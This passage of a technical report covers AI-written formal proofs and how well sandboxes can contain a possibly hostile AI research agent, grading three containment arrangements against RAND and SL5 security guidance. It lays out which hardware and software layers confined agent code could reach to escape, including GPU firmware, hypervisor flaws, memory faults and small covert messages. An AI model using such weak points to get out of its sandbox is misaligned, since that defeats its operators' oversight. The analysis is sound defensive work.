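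### Dividing the work between people and agents

The teams work in much the same way. People decide what to prove and approve the specification. AI agents then write the proof, usually in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. A small program called a checker goes through every step, and if it rejects the proof, the agents try again.

An agent may well invent a false argument, but the checker won't accept it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof-writing is one of the best uses of language models because such errors do no harm. The checker itself has to be correct, though. Lean has more than one, and according to the Lean project (2026), a disagreement between two independent checkers exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

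The checker can't determine whether the theorem establishes anything useful about a real machine. For a proof about SP1, a system that models a RISC-V processor, the Ethereum Foundation lists what readers still have to trust, including the official description of the processor, the tools that translate it and the code into Lean, and the theorem's wording and assumptions. An assumption about DMA like seL4's, for instance, can mean that a valid proof guarantees little about a GPU server.

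### Libraries, a messaging protocol and a Linux program

The largest set of proofs came from Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

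The team started from fuzz tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. Each test runs one entry point of a library on a sample of inputs, whereas the proofs cover every input below 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proven property as a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

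These proofs apply to chosen entry points on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled Linux. The libraries were linked to musl, a compact version of the standard C library. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run them on x86 or Arm with glibc, a much larger version. A library in a server's gateway may therefore have the same source code as a proved one but different machine code.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code tackled a more specific set of properties, the core cryptographic protections of the Signal messaging system. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the agents verified these protections down to machine instructions in a four-week project. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes DeepMind's account of the method, in which researchers and models translated Signal's security goals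 into formal specifications and human experts reviewed every one. After writing the proofs, the agents selected about 1% of the codebase for a second human review.

DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. When it ran the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and showed that those versions couldn't be verified. This is a good control because a specification too weak to exclude the flaws would have let those versions pass. A reviewer could ask any supplier of a verified product for the same test.

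Published line counts for the proof range from over three million to about 6.5 million. The higher figure is from EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), which also explains that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal, Signal's code library.

The third team, from the security company Zellic and its partner V12, worked on the processors that most servers use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about one complete Linux program, from when the kernel starts it until it exits. Every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. A run may crash earlier, while glibc is starting up, but the theorem limits what the program can do then too.

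Much of the difficulty came from glibc, which on x86 executes around ten times as many distinct instructions before the main function as musl does on RISC-V. One string-comparison routine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version glibc used, while musl's has 14 instructions and four jumps. The team began in mid-September and published on 30 October.

The proof assumes the exact processor model of the team's test machine, a single-threaded program, and a kernel that always grants certain memory requests. It also assumes that nothing outside the program interferes with it. Like Anthropic's proofs, it takes the Linux kernel's behaviour as given. Both results can therefore strengthen the programs that run on a server, such as the gateway in arrangement B, but neither verifies the kernel that keeps those programs apart.

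### An operating-system kernel

The best evidence about the lower layers comes from *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), in which MIT researchers used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel that was not designed with verification in mind. Verifying its 6,657 lines of C and assembly took about 1.6 million lines of proof and 102 days, including the time to build a new proof framework.

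The proof covers the compiled kernel on a modelled eight-core RISC-V computer, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. It also covers the boot code, the assembly and the TLB handling, which seL4's proofs assume to be correct. It implies that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory. It also implies that if a user types a command at the console to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed errors.

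A system that never printed anything would also satisfy that theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it produces output. The proof also doesn't cover confidentiality, which is a more serious gap for containment because one process might still learn another's data. seL4's proofs rule out such leaks for some configurations, except through timing channels.

People also did a good deal of the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the framework in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications. In total, their prompts were about three times as long as their paper.

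The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of source code. At that ratio, a driver with a million lines would need about 240 million lines of proof, only a third more than Claude wrote for the 123 libraries. The ratio could be much higher for a driver, because it has more interacting parts. Still, the amount of proof needed is no longer an obvious reason not to try.

Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* reports that Theorem and Anthropic have also proved isolation properties of a sandbox built on xv6. These are the right kind of properties to prove for a containment claim, but no data centre runs its workloads on xv6.

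### Specifications for drivers and hypervisors

Some properties need almost no specification because they apply to every program. For example, no program should use memory it has released or write past the end of a buffer. Other properties depend on what the program is for, so somebody has to write them down. The table applies this distinction to flaws from the layers under a sandbox.

| Flaw | What a proof would have to show | New specification needed |
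|---|---|---|
| Januscape, in KVM | The kernel never uses memory it has released | Very little |
| PwnEscape, in host networking | The kernel never reads or writes outside the permitted memory | Very little |
| CVE-2026-99312, in KVM | A guest reaches only the memory assigned to it | A short isolation rule |
| CVE-2025-23266, in the Container Toolkit | An image can't influence which code runs with the host's privileges | A rule specific to the toolkit |
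| VMScape, in the processor | Branch predictions reveal none of the host's secrets | A confidentiality rule and a model of the predictor |

The first two rows are encouraging. Most of the flaw types in NVIDIA's September 2026 driver bulletin were also memory errors, so a proof of memory safety for that driver would be valuable even if nobody specified what the driver should do.

A full specification is much harder. Signal's security goals exist independently of its code, so DeepMind's experts could compare the formal version with them. NVIDIA's driver has no public document that defines the correct result of every request. An agent could draft a specification from the source code, but it might copy the code's mistakes, and the driver could then be proved correct despite them. Engineers who know what the driver is meant to do would have to review the draft, and most of them work at NVIDIA.

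Even well-documented code can have a faulty specification. In February 2026 CE Labs, which develops the libcrux cryptographic library, wrote that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software (2026) replied that it had found three, two of them in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys. The firms were already in a bitter dispute over other flaws, so this is one side's account. But a proof checker can't catch errors in a specification, however long the proof is.

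### Concurrency

Kaashoek and Zeldovich handled eight cores sharing memory through concurrent separation logic, in which each part of a proof states which memory it owns.

Suppose two cores update the same counter, which is protected by a lock. While the lock is free, it owns the counter. A core that takes the lock receives ownership, changes the counter and gives ownership back when it releases the lock. No other core can touch the counter in between, so the proof can treat the change as if only one core existed. The researchers then proved once, for the whole framework, that these rules hold however the cores, interrupts and devices interleave.

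Researchers had used this logic for years, but applying it by hand to every machine instruction is extremely tedious. Agents make that practical, so less laborious proofs reduce this obstacle the most. A small kernel now has a multicore proof, which seL4 still lacks.

The result doesn't transfer automatically to a large server. Linux uses many more techniques for sharing data without locks than xv6 does. The xv6 proof also assumes a particular memory model, which is the set of rules for the order in which cores see one another's writes. Arm processors allow more reordering, so a proof for an Arm server would need a different model and probably a lot of new work.

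### Devices without public documentation

A driver's proof also needs a model of the device. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote models of serial ports, an interrupt controller and a disk controller that uses DMA. Readers have to trust that these match the hardware. Outsiders can't write an equivalent model of an NVIDIA GPU, because the company hasn't published what most of the card's control registers do. An agent could experiment with a real card, but that wouldn't show how the card behaves in states the agent never tried.

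One way around part of the problem is to model the card as hostile, able to send the driver any data and write anywhere the IOMMU permits. Someone could then try to prove that the driver never corrupts the kernel's memory, whatever the card does. Such a proof needs no documentation of the card's internal workings, and it would have exposed the unchecked values that GPUBreach used to attack the host's driver.

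The hostile-card model can't show that the card keeps two programs' memory apart, because that depends on how the card interprets the page tables the driver sets up, and a hostile card could ignore them. For containers that share a GPU, the reviewer would still need NVIDIA's evidence about the hardware and firmware. With passthrough, the host relies mainly on the IOMMU, so the model fits much better.

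Fonseca reports that a start-up, SF-Tensor, is translating NVIDIA's PTX language into Lean to prove that GPU programs are correct. This could help verify the fixed programs that run the model in arrangement B, but it wouldn't restrict an agent in arrangement A, because the agent can send the card a program that nobody has proved correct.

### Closed and encrypted firmware

A proof about machine code, like Zellic's, doesn't require the source code, and it covers whatever the compiler produced. An outsider could in principle verify closed firmware this way if the file is readable and the processor's instructions are documented. It would still be hard to specify what the firmware should do, and the firmware interacts with hardware that the manufacturer hasn't described.

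If the manufacturer encrypts the firmware file, outsiders can't start a proof. Better AI agents don't help, because only the manufacturer can supply the code. The same is true of parts of a processor's microcode.

The manufacturer could do the work itself, as NVIDIA already uses SPARK to prove properties of some of its firmware. The manufacturer could let an independent laboratory run the checker on the secret code, then publish the specification and the hash of the proved version. Operators could use attestation to confirm that a card had loaded that version. Cheaper proofs make this more affordable, but customers would probably have to demand it.

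### Code that changes every month

A proof covers one version of a program. Before AI agents, even a small change to the program could require a lot of new proof work, and Lean's developers recall that minor code edits broke the proofs that older automatic tools produced. Agents should be good at repairing proofs because they can use much of the existing proof as a guide. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their whole development to Lean from Rocq, the proof system they first used. This suggests reworking a very large proof is feasible, though the kernel itself stayed the same.

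Proofs about machine code are especially sensitive to change. A new compiler version can rearrange a program's instructions even when its source hasn't changed, and the old proof then no longer applies to the deployed binary.

The time needed to repair a proof matters as much as the cost. Suppose a driver gets an update every 30 days and agents need seven days to prove each new version. An operator who installs updates immediately would run unproved code for seven of every 30 days, or about 23% of the time. If each proof took four weeks, as the Signal project did, the figure would be about 93%. Waiting for the proof before installing an update would avoid running unproved code but leave known flaws in place, which is usually worse.

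No one appears to have published a measurement of how long agents take to update a proof when a large driver or the Linux kernel changes. Until someone does, small components that rarely change are better candidates for verification. AWS followed this approach when it moved isolation out of its larger hypervisor into the Nitro Isolation Engine.

### Physical faults

Software proofs can account for some physical events. In the xv6 model, the power can fail at any moment, and the researchers proved that the file system stays consistent when it does. Rowhammer is harder to include, because no kernel can guarantee isolation if the model allows any bit to flip at any time.

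A useful theorem therefore has to assume a limit on memory errors, for example that error correction repairs every flipped bit. GPUThor exceeded that limit on a real card, so a theorem that assumed it would not have applied to that card, even though the theorem would still have been true.

Proofs about chip designs don't solve this either. Chip makers already prove that parts such as arithmetic units are correct and test larger designs in simulation, and Harmonic, an AI company, recently announced that its Aristotle agent can verify hardware as well as software. Such proofs can show that a chip's logic is right, but whether charge leaks between its memory cells depends on how the factory made it, and only physical tests can provide evidence about that.

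The model of the hardware can also be wrong in more ordinary ways. During the xv6 work, the researchers found 11 bugs in the kernel, one in the official RISC-V description and one in the tool that translates that description into Lean. The last two matter because a proof would normally assume that both the description and the tool are correct.

### How far the optimists and sceptics disagree

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has called for developers to verify far more software than they do today, and the argument for doing so is mainly about cost. Kleppmann argues that AI makes verification both cheaper and more necessary, since people can't review all the code that AI writes. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes further and claims that checking proofs by machine is now essential to productivity. Its evidence comes partly from one developer's own projects,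 so it's a weaker guide to other people's costs than the published results from MIT or DeepMind.

The optimists have the better argument on ordinary software. People have now used AI to prove properties of 123 existing libraries, and of a multicore kernel in 102 days. Two years ago, a sceptic could reasonably have said that nobody would do either. Fonseca expects prices to rise, however, noting that AI companies currently subsidise the use of their models.

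Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises a different objection. Proofs work on systems with complete, exact rules, and Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology offer no such rules. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the starting state of the world. Dickson was mainly disputing the idea that proofs could soon guarantee that AI systems behave safely in the physical world, which none of the 2026 results attempts to do.

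Both points are weaker when applied to a sandbox. A processor's instructions have exact rules, and the xv6 researchers could use a published version of them. They could also state the starting conditions exactly, as the bytes of the kernel file and the disk image, and measured boot can provide evidence that a real server started from the expected files. But Dickson's objection still applies to memory cells, undocumented devices and people with physical access to the machine, where easier proofs haven't changed much.

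A proof also has no effect if nobody uses the code it covers. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists missing tools, high costs and lack of adoption as the main barriers. It predicts that AI will reduce costs, but that large projects and organisational inertia may remain difficult for some time. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes paying verification engineers to work inside companies and running a contest in which teams build and attack increasingly hardened sandboxes.

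KVM would be a good test of the optimists' case. AI agents could try to prove that its guest-handling code is memory-safe in the x86 and Arm builds that servers run, then keep that proof current through a year of kernel updates.

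## A worked assessment of three containment arrangements

An operator choosing a sandbox today can't wait for a proof of KVM and has to combine whatever evidence exists for each layer. Suppose the operator wants to confine a research agent that writes and tests its own software. Suppose also, as in Vercel's public challenge, that the agent's code is hostile and has root in its virtual machine.

### The set-ups

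An operator can build any of the three arrangements well or badly, so the assessment needs exact set-ups.

- **A:** The agent has its own virtual machine, with one data-centre GPU in passthrough. The GPU driver and NVIDIA's toolkit are inside the guest, and the agent can't change the image.
- **B:** The agent has a Firecracker virtual machine on a Linux server without a GPU. A gateway on a separate machine passes text between the agent and the GPU machines that run the model.
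- **C:** The set-up is the same as in A, but on a cluster with no connection to the outside. The management network is inside the isolated area.

In all three arrangements, the IOMMU is on, nested virtualisation is off, no NVLink connects the agent's GPU to others, and the agent's machine can't contact the management network. If any of these isn't true, the affected cells change.

Each cell in the table shows whether confined code can send input to the layer, followed by the best grade that public evidence supports.

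| Layer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container and guest kernel | Reachable, tested | Reachable, tested | Reachable, tested |
| Hypervisor and emulated devices | Reachable, tested | Reachable, tested (proved in part on Graviton5) | Reachable, tested |
| Host networking and storage code | Reachable, tested | Reachable, tested | Reachable, tested |
| Device assignment and IOMMU | Reachable, tested | Not reachable, tested | Reachable, tested |
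| GPU driver | Reachable inside the guest, tested | Not directly reachable, tested | Reachable inside the guest, tested |
| GPU firmware | Reachable, attested | Not directly reachable, attested | Reachable, attested |
| GPU memory | Reachable, tested | Not directly reachable, tested | Reachable, tested |
| Server firmware and microcode | Not reachable, attested | Not reachable, attested | Not reachable, attested |
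| Management controllers | Not reachable, tested | Not reachable, tested | Not reachable, tested |
| Links between GPUs | Not reachable, trusted | Not reachable, trusted | Not reachable, trusted |
| Cluster orchestration | Not reachable, tested | Not reachable, tested | Not reachable, tested |
| Model-serving software | Reachable, tested | Reachable through the gateway, tested | Reachable, tested |
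| Boundary with other networks | Reachable firewall, tested | Reachable gateway, tested (a proved kernel is possible) | No connection, tested by inspection |

### The cells that decide the outcome

A layer can affect whether containment holds only if confined code can reach it and its failure would break the confinement. That rules out the guest kernel, because it is inside the virtual machine, and the server's firmware, because a guest normally can't reach it.

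In arrangement A, the outcome depends on the GPU's firmware and on the code that assigns the card to the guest. The public evidence for the firmware goes no further than attestation. If the firmware fails, the host relies on the IOMMU and the device-assignment code, which the seL4 and AWS proofs don't cover.

The "tested" grade for GPU memory in A is also weak, because researchers have tested little high-bandwidth memory. A reviewer should reject A for hostile code if the card is an Ampere workstation model with GDDR6 or the agent runs only in a container.

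B avoids all of this by keeping the agent's programs off the GPU. Whether it contains the agent depends on the hypervisor, the host's networking code, and the gateway with the serving software behind it. People have recently tested the first two heavily and found serious flaws. That is better evidence than exists for GPU firmware, because the operator knows what the flaws were and can check that the fixes are in place.

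Renting a Graviton5 instance would improve the hypervisor cell in B, but not to a full "proved", because the proofs don't yet cover PCI devices, as Chong and colleagues acknowledge. A guest needs a network card and a disk even if it has no GPU, so the operator should ask AWS how the engine handles those devices. The unproved code is still tested. Mulligan reports that AWS also uses property-based testing, which checks general rules on many generated inputs, and Kani, a tool that checks Rust code exhaustively up to a set limit.

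C has the same software entries as A, so an escape is about as likely. Its advantage is in the last row, and that entry is only as reliable as the latest inspection of the physical gap.

If this agent can work without a GPU, B is the best choice. If an escape to the internet would be catastrophic, the operator should put B inside an isolated cluster, which adds the physical gap to B's short list of exposed layers. A is defensible when the agent has to run its own GPU programs and the operator could recover from an escape, for example because the server holds nothing valuable and its network access is narrow.

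### How much code a proof covers

Line counts show how far the proofs are from covering a whole sandbox. seL4's developers count about 10,000 lines of verified code. The figures for Firecracker, Linux, NVIDIA's modules and the firmware are rounded estimates, which a reviewer should replace with counts from the operator's own builds.

| Component | Approximate size | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 lines | Yes, in verified configurations |
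| Nitro Isolation Engine | AWS's announcement gives no line count | In part |
| Firecracker | 50,000 lines | No |
| NVIDIA's open kernel modules | 1 million lines | No |
| Linux kernel, all source code | 40 million lines | No |
| GPU firmware image | Tens of megabytes | No public proof of the whole image |

In arrangement A, no proof covers any of the counted code, with either containers or passthrough. With containers, the count is about 41 million lines, made up of Linux and NVIDIA's modules. With passthrough, NVIDIA's modules move into the guest and are no longer counted, which leaves about 40 million lines.

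In B as described, the share is also 0%. Suppose the operator runs the gateway on a verified configuration of seL4. The counted code is then Linux, Firecracker and seL4, or 40.06 million lines, and the proof covers 10,000 of them:

10,000 ÷ 40,060,000 ≈ 0.025%

That is about one line in 4,000. This figure exaggerates the problem because the full Linux source includes drivers and support for processor types that the server doesn't use. If confined code could reach only one million lines of the host kernel, the share would be 10,000 ÷ 1,060,000, or about 0.9%. The one million is illustrative, but no realistic figure would bring the share close to half.

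The same sum isn't possible for B on Graviton5, because Saidi calls the engine's code base "minimalist" without giving its size, and the 330,000 lines AWS reports are models and proofs. The engine would also change what belongs in the count, because it stops the rest of the hypervisor from directly accessing guests' memory.

Line counts are also a rough guide because they omit closed firmware and give a line that checks a guest's memory access the same weight as one that prints an error message. A proof may cover memory safety but not confidentiality. The position of the proved code matters more than its share of the total. Ten thousand proved lines that every request has to pass through can protect a lot of unproved code behind them, which a million proved lines elsewhere may not do.

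Proof is also much better evidence than testing that a line of code is correct. The seL4 project cites a study in which researchers tested C compilers with a bug-finding tool called Csmith. As of early 2011, CompCert, which has a correctness proof, was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith couldn't find errors that produced wrong code, even after about six years of processor time.

### When a second boundary helps

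Operators often respond to weak evidence by adding another boundary. This works well if the boundaries fail independently. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real product.

Suppose each of two boundaries has a 10% chance of failing during a project, and confined code gets out only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance is:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

Now suppose both boundaries depend on a shared component, such as a host kernel, that has a 5% chance of failing and would take both down. Confinement fails if the shared component fails, or if it holds but both boundaries fail separately:

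0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%

| Illustrative case | Chance that confinement fails |
|---|---|
| Two boundaries at 10% each, nothing shared | 1% |
| One boundary at 10%, relying on a component at 5% | 14.5% |
| Two boundaries at 10% each, sharing a component at 5% | 6% |
| Two boundaries at 1% each, sharing a component at 5% | 5% |
| Two boundaries at 10% each, sharing a component at 2.5% | 3.5% |

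The second boundary is still worth having, because it cuts the risk from 14.5% to 6%. After that, making both boundaries ten times stronger lowers the risk by only about one percentage point, while halving the risk from the shared component lowers it by about two and a half. An operator in this position should therefore work on the shared component.

In A, a virtual machine and a firewall on the same server share the host kernel. B improves on this by putting the gateway on a separate machine, ideally with a different kernel. The physical gap in C shares no software with the virtual machines it isolates, but the two may share administrators, so one person's mistake could weaken both.

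### RAND's security levels

Published guidance for AI data centres mostly concerns theft rather than escape, but it covers many of the same layers. The US research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels for protecting a model's weights, each describing the attackers that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Independent security layers | Examples of requirements |
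|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified | Modern processors with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | None specified | Security updates on production systems within 21 days |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two | Critical updates on production systems within seven days, including firmware and microcode |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Four | Source-code audits of all hardware, and confidential computing |
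| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight | A completely isolated network, and formal verification of key hardware |

Under RAND's strict definition of independence, each layer should remain secure even if all the others have failed, and reviewers test each one separately. Two boundaries on one host kernel therefore count as one. The calculation above shows why independence matters more than the number of layers. Eight independent boundaries, each with a 10% chance of failure, would almost never all fail, but if they all depended on one component with a 5% chance of failure, the total risk would still be about 5%.

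None of the three arrangements meets the SL4 requirement for hardware. RAND wants operators to use only hardware whose source code has passed an audit, and it describes GPUs and network cards as "a particularly large gap". The GPU firmware row in the table shows the same gap two years later. The requirement also applies to B because its GPU machines hold the weights, even though the agent's code never runs on them.

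At SL4, RAND also recommends replacing general-purpose software at the boundary with simple hardware that can't run arbitrary code. A text gateway is a good candidate because it does so little. Another recommendation that would suit C is to place test software inside the protected area and have it repeatedly try to contact an outside address, which would quickly reveal a mistake in the isolation.

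Some of RAND's measures help prevent theft of the weights but don't help with containment. SL4 includes a hardware limit on output, for example 5% of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, copying the weights would take 20 years. But a password or a short message to an outside accomplice is a few bytes, so it would get through immediately.

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim that an arrangement "meets SL4" is therefore about which measures are in place, and reasonable experts would still differ about how much protection they give.

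### The Security Level 5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is turning RAND's highest security level into a detailed standard. In March it published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft adds requirements to SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, and concentrates on those that take years to prepare. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

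The draft describes an air-gapped network with smaller "Weight Enclaves" inside it for the systems that handle the weights. When AI models run research experiments, their code runs outside the enclaves, in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. This is close to B inside C, the strongest combination in the assessment above.

Thiergart and colleagues would require AI accelerators, the general term for GPUs and similar chips, to have:

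- a built-in root of trust and a hardware identity
- memory isolation that the accelerator controls, so that the host can't override it
- encrypted links to other accelerators
- firmware that the manufacturer has signed, with attestation
- protection against physical tampering

According to the draft, current products fall short; in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, for example, memory isolation and code verification depend on the server's processor.

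Buyers would test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the isolation blocks the host, that attestation works and that the card rejects unsigned firmware. An official firmware image with a serious flaw could pass all three tests.

Like confidential computing, the accelerator requirements mainly protect the card from its host, and most of them apply only inside the Weight Enclaves. If an AI-run experiment outside the enclaves needs a GPU, a reviewer would have to assess that machine as arrangement A. The draft recognises misaligned AI models as an insider threat but leaves specific measures against them to later versions.

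The draft handles shared failures well in one place, the links between facilities. Each link needs two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that one supplier's flaw can't expose the traffic. The requirement covers only these devices. Extending it to the kernels and hypervisors around an agent would address the shared-component problem in the calculation.

### Narrower designs and other standards

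In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was not yet possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that operators could build today with proven technology. The main difference is scope, as the newer design only runs already trained models, on fixed software with limited connectivity. It uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and formal methods for the most important components.

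In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) similarly conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside", and they favour custom designs with no networking. Such a facility could run the model in B very safely, but it couldn't host the agent's own code, because the agent writes and runs new programs and the facility's software is fixed.

Other standards are less complete. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, on 27 July, with comments due by 25 September. It covers threats including firmware integrity, accelerator vulnerabilities and tenants who share equipment, according to the law-firm summary *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a separate US government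 framework, so operators don't yet have one settled standard to follow.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends that operators isolate their management networks, restrict access to the management controllers and vet firmware suppliers as interim steps. These steps fit the table's lower rows. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the European standards body ETSI has included isolation between users of an accelerator in its requirements for AI computing platforms.

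An industry audit scheme may be the most direct way to improve the firmware cells. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that the Open Compute Project, a group that develops shared data-centre designs, started the S.A.F.E. scheme in 2023, in which approved outside reviewers examine hardware and firmware and publish reports. In January 2026 the group added S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for particular kinds of device. A public report on the exact GPU firmware in use would raise that cell in A from "attested" to "audited". A reviewer can ask NVIDIA and the operator whether one exists.

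### What B and C cost

The main drawback of B is that the agent can't run its own GPU programs. This may hardly affect an agent that writes ordinary software, but one that tries to speed up GPU code can't measure whether a change worked, which is most of the job. The operator can have people review finished programs and run them elsewhere, but a test that takes seconds could then involve hours of waiting. Automating the hand-over to avoid this delay would turn B back into A.

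B probably slows ordinary use very little. If the gateway adds 10 milliseconds to an answer that takes a model 10 seconds to generate, the delay is 0.1%, though it would slow down an agent that makes thousands of very short requests more. A gateway that accepts only text also blocks images and large files until somebody extends it, and each extension increases what confined code can reach.

C restricts the agent's work far more. The agent can't search the web, install a library or call an outside service unless staff have already brought the material in. Under the SL5 draft, outside data has to wait in a separate staging area until it passes screening, and people review anything the automated checks flag. This slows research that depends on recent papers or software. Thiergart and colleagues also admit that current screening can't reliably detect sophisticated attacks.

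Getting results out is slow too. RAND's SL5 benchmark allows at most 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network, after several people have approved the transfer. That is plenty for text, but a two-terabyte copy of a model would take 40 months. The SL5 draft instead uses encrypted physical media for large transfers between enclaves, and it warns that training one model across several sites may prove infeasible.

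The draft also changes everyday work by banning interactive coding inside the Weight Enclaves, where staff have to test and sign all code before it runs. It allows faster experiments on the confined machines outside, which limits the loss of productivity. Two authorised people have to be present whenever anyone enters the secure area, so even replacing a failed GPU takes planning. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review at SL4 because they depend on so much other software. The operator would have to put great effort into securing them or build replacements.

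RAND's experts disagreed about how severe some of these drawbacks are. Several considered output limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others expected them to be ineffective and to severely harm legitimate work. An operator can resolve part of this disagreement with little effort by recording for a month how much data its agents need to send out and how often they need a GPU. If only a few jobs need one, those jobs can run under arrangement A on servers that hold nothing else of value, and the rest can move to arrangement B.
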